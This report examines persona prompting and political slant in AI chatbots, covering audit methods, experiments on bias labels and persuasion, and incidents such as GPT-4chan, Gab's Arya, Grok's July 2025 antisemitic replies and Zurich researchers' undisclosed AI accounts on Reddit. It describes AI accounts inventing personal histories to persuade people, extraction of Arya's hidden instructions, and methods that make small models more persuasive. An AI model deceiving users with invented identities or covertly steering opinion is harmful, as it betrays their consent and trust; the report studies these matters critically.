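Some differences between racial groups appeared across many unrelated situations. In 20 cases with a choice between a formal channel, such as a booking form, and an informal one, such as a text message, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas. An assistant that kept assuming its Native American user preferred informal arrangements could leave that person with fewer written records when they needed a refund or wanted to complain, even if each text message was harmless on its own. In 48.6%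 of cases, all 20 personas in at least one group made the same choice, despite their different backgrounds and personalities.

If a situation showed no significant difference, GPT-5.4 could write a new one, up to three times. The researchers did not correct for these repeated attempts, so some of the 506 cases are probably due to chance. To check, they reran 306 of the cases on two other models. The groups' choices followed the same order in 92.8% of those cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94.1% on Qwen3.8-Max, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

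However, the rerun used the same written personas. If the description of a very conservative man mentions that he loves his paper planner, any model will probably have him fill in the census on paper. The stereotype could then come from the descriptions rather than from the models that made the choices. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), which introduced the method, included a version where the agents had only a name and a group label. Running the 506 cases that way would help separate the two explanations.

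### How to run an audit

Suppose a newspaper wants to offer a chatbot that answers as a conservative, and an auditor has to check how it writes about different religious groups.

The auditor first needs two baselines. Running the model with no persona shows what the newspaper's choice changes overall, and running it with a neutral persona, such as "a person", shows how much of that change comes from having any persona. Every run should use the model version, temperature and reasoning setting that readers will get.

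An auditor should vary only one attribute at a time. If the auditor compares "a conservative" with "a young liberal woman", no one can tell whether politics, age or gender caused the difference. Likewise, requests for texts about different religions should differ only in the religion they name. The form of the cue also matters when testing how the chatbot treats its readers. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that signalling the same identity in different ways can lead to different results.

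The auditor repeats the test with several wordings of the persona and the requests. The number of texts needed depends on how small a difference matters. If about 10% of texts are negative, measuring the gap between two groups with a 95% margin of error of 3 percentage points takes roughly 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 770 texts about each group. With that many texts, the auditor would still miss a real gap of 3 points about half the time.

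The main result should be the gap between groups, compared with the gap at baseline. Auditors need to count refusals separately, because a chatbot that declines to discuss Islam but writes warmly about Christianity could look polite in the texts it does produce. They also need a stricter significance threshold when they make many comparisons. For 24 comparisons, a simple correction is to divide the usual 0.05 by 24, which gives about 0.002.

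The tool used to score the output also needs auditing. Many earlier studies relied on Perspective, and Perspective API's notice, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, confirms that the service will close after December 31, 2026, without migration support. Researchers who want to compare future results with old ones should score a set of texts with both Perspective and its replacement before then, and keep the texts for scoring with other tools later. Perspective may be hardest to replace for languages other than English. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a purpose-built Chinese classifier only labels text as offensive or inoffensive, while Perspective gives a graded score.

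Another language model can judge the output, but its ratings will also reflect a viewpoint. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy with those of people from different groups. With no persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Telling a model to rate as a member of a minority group tended to move its ratings further from that group's real ratings, most of all for offensiveness.

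Simulated raters are no substitute for a panel of people. In one example, four women rated an angry comment about men who make laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Llama 70B, rating as a woman, gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) also found that the persona whose labels best matched a group's was often not that group's own.

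Finally, people should read a random sample of the texts without knowing which persona produced each one. Kumar and colleagues had three annotators compare 100 pairs of stories, each pairing a story written with a personality trait and a neutral one. The majority judged the story with the trait to be more stereotyped in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi ones. This supports the overall finding, but many individual stories don't fit it.

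Human reviewers can miss problems too. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people which of two cases deserved review more. People given the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Cases about gender got the lowest priority. In one of them, every non-binary persona insisted on making its own name tag, and a participant thought this "actually seems believable". The newspaper's auditor should therefore include reviewers from the religious groups in question and record their disagreements, because an average could hide an objection that only a few of them noticed.

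## Does knowing a model's bias protect the people who use it?

Suppose the newspaper's conservative chatbot passes its audit and the newspaper labels it "conservative" above the chat window, so readers know which way its answers lean. Much of the case for selectable bias depends on the assumption that this knowledge protects readers, because people can allow for a slant they know about.

### The case for a selectable slant

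Ordinary assistants already give users slanted answers without labeling them as slanted. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants from six developers on five subjects, including abortion, Catalan independence and pineapple on pizza. It found that each system has its own alignment, which can depend on who is asking. Claude refused to engage with most users but engaged more with conservatives, without adapting its views to theirs. Grok adapted to conservative users and gave liberals centrist answers. Someone who uses only one assistant would find this hard to notice.

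If some bias is unavoidable, it seems better to disclose it. Readers of a party newspaper know to be careful with its account of a budget, and users of a chatbot labelled "conservative" could be similarly careful with its answers.

Readers may also notice their own assumptions when they see labelled answers side by side. Someone who thinks stricter gun laws are common sense may learn from OpinionGPT's "conservative" answer that other people base their views on a different fear.

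Talking to a chatbot that represents the other side may also reduce hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans spent five minutes learning about immigration from a chatbot that spoke as a typical member of the opposing party, while a control group discussed cats and dogs with the same model. The paper reports that the political conversation reduced animosity. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), an experiment with 1,983 participants, also reports a benefit from talking to a chatbot that represents a political group. But less hostility doesn't prove that people learned what their opponents think. The chatbot in the immigration experiment was designed to be polite, and a flattering portrait of the other party could reduce hostility as effectively as an accurate one.

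The most developed argument is that one model can serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. Suppose 70% of people in a country think assisted dying should be legal, and someone there asks a model whether it should be.

- An **Overton-pluralistic** model sets out all the reasonable positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a public finds acceptable.
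- A **steerably pluralistic** model answers from a chosen perspective, such as Catholic teaching or utilitarianism.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model, asked many times, favours legalisation in 70% of its answers.

Selectable bias is the steerable form. Let A be the set of perspectives on offer. A model M is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for any question x and any perspective a in A,

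M(x, a) = y, where y faithfully reflects a

"Faithfully" means that the answer is consistent with the perspective or follows from it. Sorensen and colleagues argue that if a model is aligned so heavily to one set of values that nobody can steer it toward others, it is of little use to people who don't share those values.

The definition suits doctrines better than populations. A utilitarian answer to a dilemma may be fairly clear, but no single answer faithfully reflects a divided population. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a model representing a population may have to give a range of answers. They also warn that broad categories can hide differences among the people they describe.

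Someone also has to choose which perspectives the model can adopt. Sorensen and colleagues would exclude some, such as hate speech, and accept that the choice can be arbitrary. An operator that offers "liberal" and "conservative" but not "socialist" has made a political decision, so letting users choose a bias doesn't remove the problem of neutrality.

### The case against

A model that can take any perspective lets users compare viewpoints, but it may end up giving some users only the view they already hold. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, counts personalisation to a user's own values as a kind of steerable pluralism.

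A label can also make a caricature seem authoritative. Personas often exaggerate the differences between groups, and labeling such an answer "conservative" presents it as what conservatives think. A liberal reader who knows few conservatives is unlikely to notice the exaggeration.

Even an accurate label may be too simple. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model's average lean can differ from its lean on a particular topic. It classed Claude 4.6 Sonnet among the more conservative-leaning models on gun control, and Claude 4.5 Haiku among the more conservative-leaning on immigration. These are comparisons with other models, so the answers need not be right of centre. Still, a reader who corrected for bias by the same amount on every topic would often correct too much or too little. Labels can also go out of date. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*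 found that Grok 4.3 leaned significantly more conservative than Grok 3.

Finally, a control built for comparison can also be used for propaganda. A campaign could use a convincing "worried mother" persona to write thousands of posts, then remove the label. This is a good reason to limit some products, but only a weak argument against labels, because propagandists can already set a persona with a prompt.

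The other objections depend on how people react to a bias, and they may react differently when it is hidden, disclosed by the operator, or chosen by the user. People who choose a bias also know about it, but they probably agree with it more than a random reader would. Evidence from one of these conditions therefore may not apply to another.

### When the slant is hidden

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had set the assistant to argue either for or against social media, without telling the participants.

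People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. The effects are small, but they came from writing a single post of about five sentences.

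Convenience explains only part of the shift in what people wrote. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and accepted only 11.5% whole. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post still wrote something noticeably closer to the assistant's view.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues, including Mor Naaman from the earlier study, extended this research to subjects such as the death penalty, fracking and voting rights. They did so partly because people now see such suggestions in Gmail, Google Docs and social media. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that biased suggestions again changed what people thought.

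Conversation can have the same effect. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The participants knew they were using AI but not that it might be biased. In one task, they used it to learn about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage.

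The table shows the odds of a larger shift towards the model's side, divided by the same odds for people who used the neutral version. A value of 1 means no difference. The ratios are converted from the paper's regression coefficients, and only those above 2 are statistically significant.

| Participants and model | Topic that conservatives usually support | Topic that liberals usually support |
| --- | --- | --- |
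| Democrats, liberal model | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Democrats, conservative model | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Republicans, liberal model | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Republicans, conservative model | 1.2 | 4.1 |

People moved towards models that opposed their own politics. The shift towards the model's politics was significant in three of the four cases where model and participant differed, and in two of the four where they matched. These results don't support the claim in Fisher and colleagues' discussion that people shifted even more when the model shared their politics. Some people may have had little room to move because they already agreed with the model. The neutral model also made participants from both parties more liberal on the topics that liberals support, which left less for the liberal model to add.

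In the other task, participants divided a city's budget, showed the model their plan and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education by 5.0 and cut public safety by 6.6.

Fisher and colleagues found that 54% of the people who had used a biased model recognised the bias when asked afterwards, and that these people were influenced about as much as those who didn't recognise it. This is weak evidence about disclosure, because people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias. Those who noticed may have seen more blatant answers, which could also have influenced them more and so hidden any protection that noticing gave them. The comparison also includes only about 100 people who noticed.

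The budget conversations suggest why many people missed the slant. The biased and neutral models used much the same persuasion techniques, but the conservative model emphasised security more and the liberal one emphasised fairness more. Readers who look out for loaded language won't necessarily notice that an answer has left out a consideration.

### When someone discloses it

A proper test of disclosure assigns warnings at random, as Williams-Ceci and her colleagues did with their slanted writing assistant. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that they studied over 2,500 people in total, and that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift in attitudes. This is the most direct evidence that a label is not enough, although a warning could still reduce the shift a little without preventing it.

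Labels that reveal only that a text comes from AI also seem to do very little to reduce its persuasive effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. One group saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, another saw a label naming a human policy expert, and a third saw no label. On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.8 points.

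*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found a similar result in conversations. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one, even though 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. The study also found that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce persuasion. Readers have little reason to doubt a text just because a chatbot wrote it, but they have more when they know it is meant to persuade them.

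A warning about political bias has a larger effect if it names a side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to talk them out of it over three rounds. Beforehand, each person saw one of four screens:

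- a blank waiting screen
- a general notice that AI systems can be biased
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favours the other party
- a stronger version of that warning, with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party

The model had the same instructions in all four groups, so only the screen differed. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the lighter party warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (0.34/1.20), with a 95% interval of 16–40%. Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice did.

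Among people who had firmly held the belief, 34.4% abandoned it after the blank screen, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning. People who saw that warning wrote and argued more, so they resisted the model rather than ignoring it.

A reduction of 28% may be too little or too much. Suppose a one-sided argument shifts readers by 10 points, while a balanced account of the same evidence would shift them by 4. A 28% reduction leaves a shift of 7.2 points, which is 3.2 too many. But if the balanced account would shift them by 9 points, the same reduction leaves them 1.8 points short. To correct properly, readers need to know how far the answer departs from the evidence, and they can't learn that from a label such as "conservative".

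In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the model argued for the economists' consensus and was instructed not to deceive. The warning protected people from being persuaded, but it also left more of them with beliefs that most economists consider wrong and made them less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. If labels work the same way, a conservative who sees "liberal" above an answer may dismiss its good arguments along with its bad ones, or avoid the liberal answer next time. Side-by-side answers would then be less likely to broaden people's views.

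### Why so much persuasion survives

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why a warning leaves most of the effect in place. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared models, prompts and training methods but not warning labels, so the study shows what makes a slanted model persuasive but not whether disclosure helps.

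Tailoring the argument to the person added very little. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. Personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by less than 1 point with every method. By contrast, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. An operator who wants to persuade people therefore gains much more from a model that produces plenty of facts than from one that knows who they are. (This concerns the audience. The experiments did not test whether a model persuades better when it speaks as a member of someone's own group.)

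Across the eight persuasion strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. With the prompt that emphasised information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. That amounts to at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation, and a reader who knows that the model leans left still has to work out which claims are wrong.

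When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive, so falsehood doesn't seem to be what persuades people. Checking claims would still protect people from believing false ones, but a one-sided selection of accurate facts could persuade them just as well.

The experiments also give more reason to worry about propaganda. The researchers took a Llama model with only 8 billion weights and trained a second model to choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could do the same without any label.

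### When the user chooses it

People who pick a conservative chatbot know its lean at least as well as people who read a warning, but they have less reason to be suspicious. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people only about bias *against* their own party, but for someone who has chosen a chatbot they agree with, a label confirming the match might increase trust.

Jakesch and colleagues found signs that people are less likely to notice even a hidden slant when it matches their own view. Only 10% of the people whose assistant supported their view noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose assistant opposed it. The true gap may be different, because the researchers asked about people's earlier views only at the end of the study. Some people the assistant had persuaded may have said they had agreed with it all along.

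*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) studies a situation closer to choosing a biased chatbot. It compares left- and right-leaning fact-checking bots whose politics matched or opposed their users'. The left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88–91% of true headlines, and the right-leaning one 80–86%, partly because of the web sources each was allowed to use. Users who want a conservative tone may therefore also get a less accurate fact-checker without being told.

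In the experiments by Jakesch, Fisher, and DiGiuseppe and their colleagues, the researchers decided which slant or warning people got, so even people whose bot matched their politics hadn't chosen it. To separate the effect of a label from the effect of choosing, researchers could first ask everyone which voice they would pick. They could then give the same conservative model to everyone who picked, say, the conservative voice. One group would get it without a label, another would get it with a label but no choice, and the third would be told they were getting the voice they had picked. Any difference in persuasion between the groups would then come from the label or from having the choice. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that about 500 people per label were enough to detect a 3-point difference, so a test of one voice would need roughly 1,500 people who prefer it.

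Such a test should also let people talk for as long as they like. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may not choose to have long political conversations outside a paid survey. People who have chosen a congenial chatbot might, and a small effect per conversation could then add up.

### Readers who never see the label

Knowing a model's bias can protect only the people who know about it. When someone uses a slanted model to edit a post, the post passes some of the slant on to readers who haven't been warned about it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) studies how this could affect a whole social network.

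They first had nine models improve or draft posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. All nine introduced a slant anyway, except in a few combinations of model and topic. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts about feminism more favourable to it, whichever side the writer was on. A model's stated opinions correlated only moderately with the slant of its edits (0.41). When asked directly about atheism, the models spoke favourably, but they tended to edit posts against it, so a label based on a model's stated opinions would have misled people.

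To study the effect on a network, Tsirtsis and colleagues represent each opinion as a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At every step, a person's new opinion is a mixture of their original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions their contacts appear to hold, with weight 1 − λ. In the simplest version, AI edits everything people write:

edited opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν is the position the AI pulls towards, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. If everyone is equally stubborn and has equal influence overall, the average opinion eventually shifts by

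one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

where the one-off bias is how much a single round of editing would change the average.

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.4, with ν = 0.8, m = 0.9 and λ = 0.3. One round of editing shifts the average by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04. The multiplier is 0.7/(0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 1.9, so the network eventually shifts by about 0.076. The shift grows because people read slanted posts, adopt some of the slant, and then write posts that the AI slants again. If people are more stubborn, with λ = 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.6, so the eventual shift is smaller than the shift from one round.

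In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with Gemma editing the posts of 60% of them, opinion on abortion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This was the highest figure across a range of settings, and no human participants took part. The simulations show how a small bias could grow, but they don't show that this has happened on any platform.

Publishing a model's instructions can fail to warn users of its bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to other people's posts, and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 38). The researchers then removed the feature's four guidelines one at a time. Without the one about "challenging mainstream narratives",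 the bias was no longer statistically significant. X had made that guideline public, but someone who read it could hardly have predicted its effect on posts about abortion.

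## What has happened when such personas reached the public?

When a model is used in public, whoever runs it decides how much people know about its slant, as researchers did in the experiments on labels and warnings. Between 2022 and 2026, one company advertised its chatbot's politics, another changed its chatbot's politics without telling users, and two sets of experimenters passed off AI accounts as people.

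### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned a model on "Politically Incorrect", a board on the anonymous site 4chan with a reputation for racist and antisemitic posts. He used GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights, and about three and a half years of the board's threads, which researchers had already collected and published. OpinionGPT, fine-tuned in a similar way on Reddit a year later, was kept private, but Kilcher had his model post on the same board it was trained on.

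Kilcher connected the model to accounts that posted automatically, without telling the board's users. By his count, the first account posted about 15,000 messages in a day, more than a tenth of all the posts on the board. He then added nine more accounts, and the total passed 30,000. The board displays a flag for each poster's country, and users grew suspicious of the many posts from the Seychelles, where Kilcher's connection appeared to be. Some guessed that a bot was writing them, while others suspected a team of people. Kilcher reported that users kept accusing one another of being bots after he stopped.

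He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company first restricted access and then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and Hugging Face could not recall those copies. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment inappropriate.

Critics, including the medical AI researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner, objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without consent or ethical review. Kilcher called it a prank and replied that nobody had pointed to any concrete harm. He has a point about the board itself, where 30,000 more hostile posts are hard to tell apart from what was already there. His argument is much weaker as a defense of releasing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could use the model on a forum for teenagers.

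A year later, 4chan users were making their own personas. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, describes how they altered Meta's LLaMA and chatbots on Character.AI to create a Black character and a young left-wing LGBTQ character. Most personas oversimplify a group by accident, but the users deliberately built these two from stereotypes. One creator was working on adding a dialect to strengthen the stereotype.

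### Gab's characters and Arya

Gab, the right-wing social network, launched chatbots with 81 characters on 23 January 2024, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*. It offered them for sale to the public as an alternative to what its chief executive, Andrew Torba, called the leftist bias of the big companies. The characters included Galileo, Charles Darwin and Adolf Hitler. A month later, WIRED counted 91. Gab labelled some characters as parodies, but not the Hitler one. Users could also build their own, with any worldview they liked.

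Gab did not publish the instructions for Arya, its default chatbot, but WIRED's reporters got Arya to list them. The listed instructions were to treat the Holocaust as exaggerated, the 2020 election as rigged and climate change as a scam, and to oppose vaccines. Chatbots can invent instructions when asked for them, but Arya's answers about the election and the climate matched the list, and Gab's CEO, Andrew Torba, didn't dispute the list. He told WIRED that the platform allows views that "dispute mainstream narratives" and that people wanted the product.

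The characters' names did not reliably indicate what they would write. A character that Gab described only as "sassy and offensive" denied the Holocaust, as the Hitler character did. Gab also had left-wing characters, and some of them attacked Gab and Torba when asked about their creator. Evidently, a persona instruction could produce output that went against the owner's interests as easily as output that served them.

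WIRED documented false and hateful answers from Gab's chatbots. Experts in the article also feared that the chatbots could radicalise people, but it gives no case of a Gab chatbot doing so. The article mentions a man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow after an AI companion encouraged him to kill the Queen. That companion was not one of Gab's, and the case provides little evidence about political personas.

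In July 2025, Gab gave Arya a much larger audience by letting X users tag it under any post. Within a few weeks it had posted more than 56,000 replies, with over 9 million views, according to Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI*. That averages about 160 views per reply. The campaign group found that about a quarter of the replies concerned antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel, but that figure doesn't show how many were hostile. The group's figures also need some caution because it credits posts that tagged Grok, Musk's chatbot, with 45 trillion views from 44 million posts, which would be about a million views each.

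Torba told Gab's users that Arya's position in the right-wing part of the political compass was a "foundational feature", but tests of its politics have given conflicting results. In the *Washington Post*'s test of June 2026, it leaned left. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* had found the opposite in about autumn 2025. Its researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both axes of the Political Compass, and the Pew Research Center's quiz put it in the furthest-right category. Asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, while nearly all the others gave both 50 or declined.

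The tests used different questions and probably different versions of Arya, but how they accessed it may matter more. The Brookings researchers used the paid chatbot, as a subscriber would. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, explains that the *Post* used an API, which lets software connect directly to the model, and added a system prompt that covered only length and style. If Gab sets much of Arya's politics through its own system prompt, the *Post*'s prompt may have replaced it, leaving a more ordinary model. In that case, the *Post*'s result would not describe what Gab's subscribers get.

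Brookings attributes Arya's conservatism to fine-tuning, but a persona prompt could produce the same quiz results. Asking the website and the API the same questions on the same day would help distinguish the two explanations. Whichever method was used, it didn't work reliably. The researchers asked each question three times, and Arya's answers differed on 42.5% of the questions. It also sometimes scrambled the words of the answer options.

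### Grok in July 2025

PolitiFact explains that Musk wanted Grok to be an alternative to chatbots he considers left-leaning. His company xAI built it, and SpaceX now offers it. Grok replies publicly when someone tags it on X, so many people who never asked it anything read its answers.

Changes to Grok's system prompt had already caused trouble before July 2025. In May, Grok repeatedly raised false claims about a genocide of white South Africans and engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt and made the prompt public, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone had also altered the prompt before an incident in February.

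Around the weekend of 4 July, xAI revised Grok's public prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI now instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI also updated some of the code around the model. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

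xAI apologised and blamed the code update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its explanation that the update had brought back old instructions no longer meant for use, and that these were live for 16 hours. The company says it found the responsible lines through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces three of them. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

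None of these lines names a group or a political position, but a chatbot that copies a post's tone, doesn't avoid causing offence and tries to be engaging could easily answer a hateful post with another. A change of tone also made GPT-4.1's answers more extreme in the economics experiment.

Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. This is compatible with xAI's later account, because an instruction to match a post's tone makes a chatbot easier to bait. But xAI investigated itself, and outsiders can't rerun the old system to check its account. The Decoder called the explanation flimsy and found that the revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok supported them with empirical evidence. So the weekend's change may also have contributed, and nothing xAI has published rules that out.

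xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt. It also found a source of slant that nobody had written into the instructions. When someone asked Grok 4 what it thought about an issue, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI, and it searched for what the company or Musk had said. Willison reports that xAI responded by adding a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had also searched the web, found jokes about the July incident and repeated the name from them. The publicity about one bad output had become material for the next.

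Over the same months, Grok's ordinary political answers moved right. When the *New York Times* put the same questions to successive versions, more than half of the answers had shifted that way by 11 July, mostly on government and the economy, according to The Decoder. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. In one exchange, Musk apologised for Grok's answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates. Brookings attributes the shift mainly to fine-tuning, but the *Times* points to simple changes in the prompt, which fit such a quick turnaround better.

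A year later, Grok still gave a mixture of left-wing and right-wing answers in both the *Post*'s test and the Swedish election study. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the Swedish study, told Chalmers University of Technology that Grok's texts contained more of Musk's political values than the other chatbots' texts did.

Some changes between model versions are visible only when an audit varies the user's politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scripted users revealed their politics in small talk before asking about abortion. Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Grok also adapted its answers on gun control, even though the user had expressed no view on it. Of the six systems, Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. A single average position would have hidden the change between versions, and most users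 would have missed it too, since each sees only their own conversations.

### The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who changes their mind can award the persuasive reply a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of successful arguments. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

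The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and the researchers say they checked each one before it went up. Some accounts invented a personal history to support their argument, posing as a survivor of sexual abuse, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model first guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and the first model used these guesses to tailor its reply. In the prompt, the researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

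The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan a year earlier. It had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers later introduced the personal tailoring without consulting the committee again.

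After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment deeply wrong and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish.

The researchers defended the experiment by arguing that society needs to know how persuasive such accounts are in real conditions before someone malicious uses them. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's debates, without experimenting on its members. A copy can't show how people respond to a live account, but the researchers could have asked for volunteers on the forum and told them that some replies would come from AI.

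An unpublished draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The AI comments could include whatever invented life experience suited the argument, which an honest member's could not, so this comparison doesn't isolate the models' skill at arguing. Tailored comments did barely better than untailored ones, which agrees with the small effect of personalisation in the large British experiments.

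The documented harm is to people's consent and trust. Members had discussed personal matters with speakers who didn't exist, and some may have changed their minds because of events that never happened. The model also exploited the identities of real groups. Personal experience is a kind of evidence, and the model made up a Black man's experience of a protest movement. Readers who discount a speaker's opinions may still believe the speaker's memories, so this deception would have been harder to correct for than a political slant.

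### America.gov

The Trump administration launched the America.gov chatbot on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal information and services. It runs on Gemini and Grok. On its first day, it answered that Joe Biden won the 2020 election and that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, contradicting claims that President Trump had promoted for years. Democratic politicians shared the answers with delight.

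The next morning, some users got refusals. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, reports that at about 9:15 the chatbot told her that it did not provide political commentary, "including election results". An Axios editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Biden had won. By the time Axios published the article that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers like those of the first day. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that, on the day the Axios article appeared, the chatbot declined a question about election fraud but rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

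Nobody outside the government has established why. The administration may have changed the instructions. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. The questions may be so close to the chatbot's threshold for being too political that whether it answers depends on chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently. America.gov also stores some answers for up to two hours and shows them to later users. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation for independent AI evaluation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said that the guardrails might also be aligning the answers with what the president or his party wants.

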